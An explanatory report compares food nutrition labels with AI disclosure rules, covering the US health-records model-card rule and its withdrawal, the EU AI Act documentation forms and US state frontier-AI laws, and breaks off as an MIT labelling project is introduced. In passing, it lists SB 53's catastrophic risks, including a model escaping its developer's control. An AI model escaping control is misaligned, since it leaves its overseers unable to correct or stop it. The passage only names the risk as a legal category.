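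The ranking of less extreme foods can also reverse when the unit changes from 100 grams to a portion. *Reference amounts utilised in front of package nutrition labelling* (Raats, Hieke and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on label units that used labels for biscuits and sandwiches based on products on the market. The less healthy biscuit has 535 kilocalories per 100 grams, nearly twice the 275 in the less healthy sandwich. But a typical portion of biscuits weighs 18 grams and a sandwich weighs 250, so the biscuits supply 96 kilocalories, about a seventh of the sandwich's 688.

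Neither ranking shows which product is healthier. The oil contains no sugar, while the bottle of soft drink contains 50 grams, more than half the EU's adult reference intake of 90 grams a day.

### How regulators patched the unit

Some foods, such as dry soup powder, change so much when prepared that nutrition values for the product as sold are of little use. EU law therefore allows producers to list values for the prepared food, provided they give sufficiently detailed preparation instructions.

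This exception led to a dispute over a Dr. Oetker muesli. According to Taylor Wessing (2019), a law firm, the side of the box listed 448 kilocalories per 100 grams of muesli and 208 for a portion of 40 grams with 60 millilitres of semi-skimmed milk. The front listed only the 208. The muesli and milk together weigh about 100 grams, so the lower figure is close to a value per 100 grams of the prepared food. It is lower mostly because of the water in the milk. Cerha Hempel's *Preliminary ruling of the CJEU on the nutrition declaration* reports that Germany's federation of consumer organisations objected to what it called a "cosmetic use of the figures".

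The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2021 that values for prepared food are allowed only if the food needs preparation and there is one predetermined way to prepare it. Muesli meets neither condition, since people eat it with milk, yoghurt, juice or fruit, or straight from the box, as SCC Online notes. The same logic could apply to AI models, which developers often test with particular tools and instructions. A developer could then use results from one such setup as the headline figures only if customers had to use the model that way.

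A second fix is a limit per portion. *Reds are more important than greens*, a study of supermarket shoppers, describes the United Kingdom's voluntary front-of-package scheme, which colours fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt green, amber or red for low, medium or high. The colours normally depend on the amount per 100 grams, but for portions above 100 grams, a high total per portion is also marked red. Fat is red above 17.5 grams per 100 grams or, in these larger portions, above 21 grams per portion. The less healthy sandwich designed by Raats and colleagues has 13.6 grams of fat per 100 grams, which would be amber, but the whole sandwich has 34 grams, so its fat is marked red.

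Nutri-Score, a front-of-package grade from A to E that several European countries have adopted, keeps the 100-gram basis but varies the rules by category. Drinks get penalty points at much lower sugar levels than solid foods do. For oils and other fats, the score uses saturated fat as a share of total fat, because the amount per 100 grams would penalise nearly all of them. This allows olive oil to score better than butter. A grade therefore means slightly different things in different categories and works best for comparing similar products, such as one oil with another.

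The EU table contains a similar adjustment. The amount of a vitamin in a food normally counts as significant if 100 grams supply 15% of the daily reference value, but for drinks the threshold is 7.5% per 100 millilitres, presumably because people drink more than that at a time. Where too much of a substance might be harmful, a figure per 100 grams does not tell people when to stop, and EU law sometimes requires portion information. Labels on foods with added plant sterols, which lower cholesterol, must define a portion, state how much sterol it contains and warn against eating more than 3 grams of added sterols a day.

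### Experiments on the two units

Raats and colleagues tested how the choice of unit affects people's judgement of food. They recruited 13,117 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden and randomly assigned each to labels with values per 100 grams, per typical portion or per half portion. Everyone rated two versions of a biscuit, a sandwich and a yoghurt, one healthier than the other. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 15, where higher means less healthy:

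| Values on the label | Biscuits | Sandwiches | Yoghurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 g | 8.64 | 7.49 | 7.23 |
| Per typical portion (18, 250 and 150 g) | 7.75 | 8.20 | 7.61 |
| Per half portion | 7.48 | 7.81 | 7.24 |

The people who saw values per 100 grams rated biscuits as less healthy than sandwiches, while those who saw values per typical portion rated biscuits as healthier, so the ratings reversed along with the arithmetic. The shifts were small, at roughly one point or less, compared with a gap of about five points between the healthier and less healthy versions. The unit made almost no difference to how well people told those versions apart.

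That last result offers only limited reassurance, because both versions of a food always had the same portion weight. Participants never had to compare an 11-gram cookie with a 25-gram one, the kind of comparison where per-serving values cause the most trouble. The experiment also cannot show which unit better reflects how healthy a food is, because its benchmark was a nutritional score calculated per 100 grams.

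Other studies support per-serving values when people are using a label rather than comparing products. *Nutrition labelling*, a review of research in the global South, cites an Indian study in which 81% of consumers could use the information when it was given per serving and only 7% when it was given per 100 grams. The gap may be so large because people can read the contents of one portion directly off a per-serving label but have to calculate them from a per-100-gram one. Consumers in Chile and South Korea also preferred portions, and a study in Lesotho found values per 100 grams useful for comparing products but harder to interpret.

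Raats and colleagues cite a study of calorie labels in which consumers liked the per-serving version best only if they considered the serving realistic and easy to picture. They also cite earlier research that found people struggle to compare products whose labels use different reference amounts. The evidence for servings is therefore strongest where the serving is standardised. The case for using 100 grams to compare products with unequal servings rests more on arithmetic than on any of these experiments.

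### One unit for comparing, another for using

Values per 100 grams let a shopper compare two yoghurts whatever the size of the pots, while someone deciding whether to eat a second pot needs the value per pot. Readers can also use each unit to check the other. The 100-gram values help them notice when a producer has chosen a small serving to make the numbers look better, and the serving values help them see that a concentrated food may matter little in the amounts people eat. The EU partly provides for this check by requiring energy in both units on the front of a package if the nutrients appear there per portion. The US two-column label pairs a serving with a whole package, so neither column has a fixed weight.

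Model cards would also need figures both per 1,000 tokens and per task. Users could not judge a whole job from the per-token figures alone, and if cards gave only per-task figures, each developer could choose a task that made its model look good.

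## The United States model-card rule for health software, 2025 to 2026

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health records in the United States have had to give their customers a model card for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alarm. Each card covers 31 items of information, called source attributes. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The federal office that introduced it decided to withdraw it, partly because it had seen no evidence that anyone was reading the cards.

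The health software rule is the closest there has been to a real trial of a mandatory AI label. It had two of the four parts of the food label's design, a list of fields and a legal duty, but lacked a reference quantity and a fixed layout. We can therefore infer little from its fate about how a full copy of the food label would have fared.

### Which tools needed a card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-records software. Certification is voluntary, but almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system uses certified software, as do roughly three in four office-based physicians (California Department of Justice, 2026). In January 2024 ONC published its HTI-1 rule, which made the source attributes a condition of certification. Developers had until the end of that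 year to comply.

HTI-1 covered decision-support tools whose models had learned relationships from data. ONC's guide to the rule (2024) includes everything from simple risk calculators to large language models, regardless of how risky their use is. Models that predict sepsis, readmission or suicide needed a card, as did models that draft clinical notes. Body mass index did not need one because it is a fixed formula.

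A records company had to fill in the card for every tool it supplied as part of its certified product, including tools made by other firms. If a hospital built its own tool or bought one elsewhere, the records software had to provide the same 31 fields, but nobody had to complete them. A doctor could therefore see two sepsis alarms in the same system, one with a full card and one with an empty card.

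The cards were inside the records software, and the hospital decided which "limited set of identified users" could open them. Those users could also edit the entries, for example after testing a tool on their own patients, and add new fields. The rule gave patients, researchers and rival developers no access. The public could see only a summary of how the developer managed the risks of its tools.

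### The 31 source attributes

ONC sorted the attributes into nine groups. Developers could mark some of them as unavailable if the information did not exist:

| Group | Attributes | Content | Could be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funder, what the tool produces and what type of output that is | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 0 |
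| Cautioned uses | 2 | Situations to avoid, known risks and limits | 0 |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, how representative and relevant the data are, and whether inputs include traits such as race or sex | 0 |
| Fairness process | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias | 0 |
| External validation process | 4 | Where, by whom, on which people and how someone tested the tool on outside data | 4 |
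| Quantitative measures | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data from the training source and in outside data, plus references to studies of patient outcomes | 3 |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and results for both in local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | 2 |

Only six of the 31 attributes are test results. They cover validity (roughly, how well the predictions match what happens) and fairness, each measured on three datasets: one from the same source as the training data, one from elsewhere, and one from the hospital using the tool. The other 25 are names, references and descriptions in free text, although a description of the training data may well include numbers.

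Developers could mark four of those six results as unavailable. The two compulsory results came from tests on data from the same source as the training data, where a model usually performs best. A hospital with different patients would learn more from results on outside data. California's letter cites a 2021 external validation of a widely used sepsis model and a news report that the model's maker later overhauled the algorithm after criticism of its faulty alarms.

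Even the compulsory results were hard to compare, because ONC prescribed no measure of validity or fairness, no baseline and no minimum score. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 80% of cases and correctly stays silent for 90% of patients without sepsis. The share of its alarms that prove right, its positive predictive value, also depends on how common sepsis is:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

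where $p$ is the share of patients who develop sepsis. If that share is 10%, then 47% of alarms are right. If it is 2%, only 14% are. One developer could report the 80%, another the 47% and a third the 14%, all for the same tool and all in compliance with the rule.

The missing reference quantity causes a similar problem, because HTI-1 let the developer report false alarms per score or per patient. If the tool scores each patient every hour, a four-day stay involves 96 scores, so a false alarm on 1% of scores means about one per stay. The rate sounds much less serious when reported per score.

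ONC allowed this flexibility because a program that drafts notes and one that predicts sepsis have no measure in common, and it wanted industry and professional bodies to work out what suited each use. But it could have set a measure for the most common kinds of tool and left the rest open, much as the FDA sets a separate reference amount for each category of food.

Checking was also much weaker than for food. ONC had no test procedure for the requirement, so developers just attested that they met it. The guide states that the rule was not meant to approve tools or guarantee their quality.

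### From proposal to withdrawal

On 29 December 2025, almost exactly a year after the compliance deadline, ONC (2025) published its proposal to remove the source attributes as part of a larger deregulatory package, HTI-5. According to the fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC planned to drop 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, revise seven and "fully remove" the model-card requirements. It also proposed to end the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

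ONC took comments until 27 February 2026. A large majority opposed removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

ONC released that rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it was considerably milder than the proposal. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counts 14 criteria removed instead of the proposed 34, and seven revised. ONC also put off its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data. The rule still removed the model-card requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, so the duty to provide the cards will have lasted just under two years.

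### The health IT office's reasons

ONC mainly argued that it had been wrong to assume source attributes would help hospitals and clinicians choose tools. Records companies had told the office that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.

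When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. Those savings had not appeared by late 2025. ONC knew of no published research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices, and it had seen no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

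ONC also accepted the complaint that companies selling similar AI tools outside the certification programme had no such duty. It lacked the legal power to impose one. Finally, developers had described the requirements as a burden that held back innovation. Part of that burden came from a different provision, which required records software to support predictive tools that used any item in a federal data standard, even phone numbers. ONC proposed to narrow that provision separately.

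Politics also played a part. ONC had cited two executive orders in support of HTI-1, one on racial equity and one on AI safety, and the new administration revoked both in January 2025. Another order required agencies to review actions taken under the AI safety order. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the AI safety order existed.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC repeated the points about clinicians and burden in the final rule and added that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the estimated savings at $1.55 billion. That estimate covers all of HTI-5, including the 14 deleted criteria, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

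### Who reads a model card

The office's claim about clinicians is plausible, since a nurse who has just received an alarm has a patient to examine and is unlikely to read 31 entries about the software first. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. Some public comments said the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, who could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with what the tool did.

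California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar case on behalf of health providers. Since 2022 his office has asked hospitals how they deal with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they buy. Many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

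Bonta also pointed out that, under the Affordable Care Act, health providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care tools use race, sex, age, disability and similar traits as inputs. The source attributes listed most of these inputs, at least for tools from the records company. Without the cards, a hospital has to ask each vendor for the same information.

One of the letter's examples suggests that free text can reveal as much as a test score. In 2019, researchers reported in *Science* that a widely used algorithm was far less likely to select Black patients for extra care. It treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. One of the source attributes describes what the tool's output represents. An honest entry there would have been "expected cost", which a careful safety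 team could have questioned. A list of inputs might not have exposed the problem.

Neither side produced good evidence that hospitals did or didn't use the cards. For both the claim about busy clinicians and the complaint about unequal rules, ONC cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to fill in the cards. The EHR Association (2026) later welcomed parts of the final rule in a brief statement that did not mention model cards.

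The lack of public evidence is also less informative than it sounds, because the cards were inside hospitals' own systems and the guide did not require anyone to count or publish how often users opened them. A purchasing committee might have studied a card only once, before approving a tool, and left no public record. ONC did have usage figures for another certified feature. Its proposal cites 2024 reports from records companies, including one that Epic's customers had used the feature to reconcile 66 million medications. Comparable figures for the model cards and a survey of hospital committees would have tested the office's claim much better.

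California's evidence shows a demand for information, but not that anyone uses the cards. The state's inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory. In his letter, the attorney general also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90% of the more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important, but they came from the coalition's own members, who could give that answer without having to act on it. The letter also mentions a Texas settlement with an AI developer over false claims about its products, which shows that vendors' statements, including those on model cards, need checking.

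Bonta argued that if providers find the cards hard to use, the government should revise them rather than abolish them. Given how thin the evidence is, that seems the better conclusion. ONC had good reason to doubt that clinicians were reading the cards but much weaker reason to doubt that administrators were, and it made its proposal after only one year.

### The voluntary cards that remain

The Coalition for Health AI has its own "applied model card", which it describes as a nutrition label for health AI. ONC had hoped in its 2024 guide that such groups would use the source attributes as a baseline for more structured cards. According to the California Department of Justice, the coalition deployed its card in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish how many tools had completed cards or whether a card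 ever changed a decision.

The coalition's card is voluntary, so HTI-5 does not abolish it. But the withdrawal ends the federal duty that made records companies gather this kind of information, which leaves hospitals with only their bargaining power to get it. A large hospital group can refuse to buy a tool without a card, but a small rural hospital probably can't.

The FDA included an example model card in its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. HTI-5 does not change that guidance either, because the guidance comes from a different agency and concerns device law. But it cannot fill the gap, because FDA recommendations do not bind developers and many of the decision-support tools in health records fall outside the agency's device review.

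Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, ask for them again with every update, do their own monitoring and record how often staff overrule the tools. It illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A developer could not have put that figure on a model card before the pilot began, because it depends on local requests and reviewers.

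### Choosing the reader before the fields

In its guide, ONC expected the information to help "healthcare systems, clinicians, and patients". Patients could not open the cards, and the other two groups need different things. ONC did not sort the attributes by reader, but many of them fit a particular person's decision:

| Reader | Decision | Most useful attributes | What HTI-1 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
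| Clinician | Whether to act on this alarm | Intended patients, cautioned uses | A short version shown with the alarm |
| Purchasing committee | Which of two tools to buy | Results in outside data | A common measure and reference quantity |
| Safety team | Whether to keep, adjust or switch off a tool | Local results, monitoring, updates | A duty to produce local results |
| Compliance officer | Whether a tool uses protected traits | Input variables | Completed cards for tools from other suppliers |

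HTI-1 was most useful to the compliance officer, who could use a list of inputs without any numbers or comparisons. It served the purchasing committee badly, even though the estimated $3 billion in savings depended on hospitals choosing more sensitive sepsis models. Committees needed to compare the models' sensitivity to make that choice, but the rule let developers choose which measure to report and leave out results from outside data. The savings might well not have happened even if every committee had read every card.

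A rule written for purchasers could have had far fewer fields. For sepsis alarms, it might have required two figures from outside data: the share of cases caught and the number of false alarms per 1,000 patient-days. A tool that raises a false alarm on 1% of its hourly scores would list 240 false alarms, which a buyer could compare directly with a rival's figure. Clinicians would need something even shorter, such as a line on each alarm showing how many of the last 100 alarms in their hospital were right.

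A card's intended reader also determines who should be able to see it. Food labels seem to work largely by pushing producers to change their recipes, and that pressure depends on the labels being public. The HTI-1 cards were visible only to selected staff at hospitals that already had the software, so a developer with poor results had little reason to fear that a journalist, competitor or prospective customer would see them.

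## Disclosure forms required of general-purpose AI developers

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about the models. The EU has a standard form with a closed list of fields, some with fixed units. But most of the answers are confidential, much as the HTI-1 cards stayed inside hospital software. The state laws require public documents but leave the layout, tests and units to the developer.

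### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build products on the models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Using the code is voluntary, but the Act's documentation duties are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency duties in another way.

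Crosses beside each field show who receives the answer. The possible recipients are the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, the national authorities, and the business customers that build on the model. In this table, "regulators" means both the AI Office and the national authorities:

| Part | Field | Format | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Developer, model name, release dates, any model it builds on | Text and dates | All |
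| | Proof of authenticity | Digital fingerprint or web address | Regulators |
| Properties | Architecture | About 20 words | All |
| | Design specifications | About 100 words | Regulators |
| | Types of input and output | Tick boxes | All |
| | Maximum input and output size | Numbers | Customers; input size also to the AI Office |
| | Number of parameters | Two significant figures | AI Office |
| | | One of eight bands | National authorities, customers |
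| Distribution | Channels and licence | Links for regulators, descriptions for customers | All |
| | Other available assets, such as code | List | AI Office, customers |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | Link and up to 500 words | All |
| | Integration, hardware, software | About 100 words each | Customers |
| Training | Main steps, reasons for design choices | About 400 and 200 words | Regulators |
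| Data | Types and sources | Tick boxes | All |
| | Cleaning and processing | About 300 words | All |
| | Collection, scope, unsuitable sources, bias | 200 to 400 words each | Regulators |
| | Number of data points | Two significant figures | AI Office |
| | | One significant figure | National authorities |
| Computing | Training time | Days | AI Office |
| | | One of four bands | National authorities |
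| | Training computation | Two significant figures | AI Office |
| | | Order of magnitude | National authorities |
| Energy | Training energy | Megawatt-hours, two significant figures | Regulators |
| | Computation in use | Two significant figures, for a described task | Regulators |

The form has no column for the public. The code requires signatories to publish contact details and encourages them to consider publishing the rest. Developers give business customers the fields meant for them without waiting for a request, while regulators must ask for theirs, state a legal basis, and request only what they strictly need.

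The precision of the disclosure also depends on who receives it. For a model with 73 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the AI Office can see the exact figure, while customers see only "50B–100B". Some bands are very wide. For example, models with 110 billion and 490 billion parameters fall into the same one.

More importantly, the form has no field for a test result. A business can use it to learn what hardware a model needs, but not how often the model makes things up. Customers can ask for more information on capabilities and limitations if they need it to build their product, and developers normally have to reply within 14 days, but two developers may reply with different measures. A separate chapter of the code covers additional documentation for the most advanced models.

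### Computation for a stated task

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* already has one field with a reference quantity, the amount of computation a model uses in operation. The field covers only computation because energy use also depends on factors other than the model. Developers describe a task and report how many floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, the model needs for it. The form gives "generating 100000 tokens" as an example of a task and 64 Nvidia A100 chips as an example of the hardware.

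The 100,000 tokens are only an example, and each developer can choose a different task. Suppose one developer reports 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for 100,000 tokens and another reports 4.0 × 10¹⁶ for 10,000. The first figure is almost 13 times the second, but restating the second for 100,000 tokens gives 4.0 × 10¹⁷, about a fifth lower than the first.

Even that conversion assumes that computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In most language models it grows somewhat faster, because the model relates each new token to the ones before it. If a token costs $a$ operations plus $b$ for every earlier token, the average cost per token in a text of $n$ tokens is

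$$\frac{C(n)}{n} = a + \frac{b\,(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose $b$ is one hundred-thousandth of $a$. Generating a single text of 100,000 tokens then takes about $1.5a$ of computation per token, while generating a hundred texts of 1,000 tokens takes about $1.005a$ per token. Both tasks generate 100,000 tokens, but the developer's figure would be about 50% higher for the first. A usable reference quantity would therefore have to fix the length of each text and of its prompt, as well as the total number of tokens generated.

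The AI Act lets the European Commission adopt binding measurement methods. Until it does, the disclosure form relies on developers' own descriptions. Even a precise per-token figure would need a per-task figure beside it.

### The EU's public summary of training data

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including those that release open models, to publish one document, a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its layout.

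Developers begin the template by identifying themselves and the model, then report the amount of each type of data in one of three bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a 10,000-fold range. Developers may also give an approximate size in a different unit.

The next part lists the sources of the data, in more detail for public sources than for private ones:

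| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of all the public data used of that type, and a general description of the others |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, types of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer used any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
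| User data | Whether the developer used any, from which services and of what type |
| Synthetic data | Names or descriptions of the models that generated it |

Under the 3% threshold, a developer that used 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2.5% of the total. Small companies can limit the list of domains to the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The last part of the form describes how the developer respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

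The summary resembles a food's ingredients list, but food producers generally have to list ingredients in descending order of weight. The Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model was trained mostly on licensed books or scraped forums.

Developers must publish the summary by the time they place the model on the EU market. If they train it further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether they used any particular work. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

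### The US state laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI for public use to post 12 items about their training data on their websites (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The number of data points "may be in general ranges", which developers can choose. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and those made for national defence.

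SB 53, also from California, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its list of seven basic items that developers must publish: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put the required information about a model in a model card or system card.

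California's legislature declared in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill's enactment. One developer could summarise a test of weapons knowledge as a percentage and another as a paragraph of expert opinion. SB 53 does contain exact numbers, but they determine which models, companies and risks it covers.

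New York's RAISE Act requires the same transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might be able to specify a test or a unit without new legislation.

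Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law built on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. It adds annual independent audits of large developers, which start in 2028 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

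| Document | What the public sees | When | Checks | Fixed layout, test or unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Contact details | When the model enters the EU market | AI Office can request the answers | Layout and some units |
| EU training-data summary | Data types, size bands, sources | By the time the model enters the EU market | AI Office, fines | Layout and size bands |
| AB 2013 | 12 items on training data | Before release, since 1 January 2026 | No dedicated agency | None |
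| SB 53 | Seven basic items, plus risk summaries and a safety framework from large developers | By deployment, since January 2026 | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation by a large developer | None |
| RAISE Act | The same report and framework as SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 | New state office and attorney general | None so far |
| SB 315 | Much the same, plus information on audit results | From 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audits | None |

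None of these documents specifies a test, which limits what even the Illinois auditors can do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes their work as compliance audits, so they will probably check mainly whether developers did what the law and their own frameworks require. An FDA laboratory can remeasure the sugar in a yoghurt because the label gives a figure in a known unit, but an auditor has no figure to check if the developer wrote a paragraph instead.

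### Fields that don't serve their aims

Shen and colleagues argue that data disclosure laws have a "specification gap", meaning that the information these laws require often cannot achieve what lawmakers want. They compared lawmakers' aims with the minimum disclosure each aim would need.

Shen and colleagues use personal information as one example. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include any. That helps someone who wants a model trained without personal data, if one exists, but it doesn't tell people whether a model was trained on their own data. To learn that, they would need a way to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training set. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and found no policy that requires it.

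Copyright disclosures have the same problem. A statement that the training data include copyrighted works is of little use to a novelist who needs to know whether a particular novel was included. The European Commission partly addresses this by recommending that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given website. But this is voluntary and covers websites rather than individual works.

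The argument is strongest for individuals with a claim of their own. A general statement may be enough for a journalist or regulator deciding where to look next. It doesn't help consumers much, although Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports that AB 2013 was meant to let them compare competing systems. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, so readers can't use it to compare two Google products. OpenAI's document is also short and general. Anthropic's has the most detail, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

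Developers also have a reason to be vague. Admitting that they used copyrighted or personal data could help someone sue them, while the state's civil penalty for breaking AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues think some developers might rationally choose not to comply.

### Five kinds of field

Sorting the fields in these documents by kind shows how little of the nutrition panel they have adopted:

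| Kind | Examples | Food counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name, release date | Product name and producer's address, a true counterpart |
| Ingredients | Types and sources of training data | Ingredients list, but without the order by weight |
| Process | Training steps, data cleaning, safety framework | Rarely on the label; mostly in factory records |
| Measured results | Energy, computation, results of risk assessments | Nutrition panel, a close counterpart only for computation in use |
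| Warnings | Intended uses, restrictions, catastrophic risks | Allergen statements and instructions, a partial counterpart |

Most fields on a nutrition panel report measured results, but very few on these disclosure forms do. Apart from limits on input and output size, the EU form requires six quantities: parameters, data points, training time, training computation, training energy and computation during use. The first five are totals for the model or its training, so only computation during use could be stated per serving.

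More detail about the training data would not make up for the missing test results, because finding out whether a model is biased requires testing it. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For example, developers can give underrepresented views more weight during training.

Allergen warnings have a partial counterpart in SB 53. Allergen laws list the substances that producers must declare, and SB 53 defines a short list of catastrophic risks. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But each developer sets its own thresholds for when a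 model's capabilities could pose such a risk, so two developers with identical test results could reach different conclusions about whether their models are dangerous.

### Trade secrets and burden

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models, and argued that forcing it to publish the information violated its right to free speech. It also said the benefit to consumers was unclear. On that last point Shen and colleagues largely agree, since it is the same specification gap that they describe.

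The trade-secret claim looks weaker. According to the online encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied, which suggests that developers can meet the requirements without revealing anything sensitive. But the filings may be harmless to developers mainly because they contain so little.

Other laws protect secrets more directly. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU form, developers give the AI Office exact figures and other recipients rounded ones, and all recipients must keep the information confidential. Another approach, used in food law, is to publish results instead of recipes. A cola company prints the sugar content on every can without revealing its formula,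 and a developer could likewise publish a failure rate without describing its training data.

Computation in use is an exception because it can reveal a model's number of active parameters, which many developers keep secret. A common rule of thumb is that a language model needs two operations per token for each parameter it uses. At 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for 100,000 tokens, that implies about 2.6 trillion active parameters. This may be why developers give the figure only to regulators under the EU form. A public version could use bands, as the form already does for model size.

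The other main objection is the burden on developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The state then aligned the law with California's, so developers at least don't have to write two different reports. California had already narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

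The EU form suggests that a standard document can be short. Its recommended word limits add up to about 3,000 words, a small fraction of a 319-page system card. Vague rules can also burden developers, who have to guess how to comply. xAI also complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level", but lawmakers had added that term in response to the bill's critics, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". A short list of fields with fixed units would have been easier to comply with and more useful to readers.

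## MIT's AI Nutrition Label and the Evaluation Cards audit

Two 2026 research projects tried to provide the comparable test results that these laws don't require. MIT's AI Nutrition Label puts every model through the same new tests and condenses the results into letter grades. Evaluation Cards collect results that others have published and show readers what is missing, without giving grades.

### From a simulated conversation to a grade

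The label came out in October 2026 together with ImpactBench, a set of tests of how chatbots treat their users. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Reading the Label on AI* (2026) lists the partners as the MIT Media Lab, the Psychology of Technology Institute and groups at two business schools.

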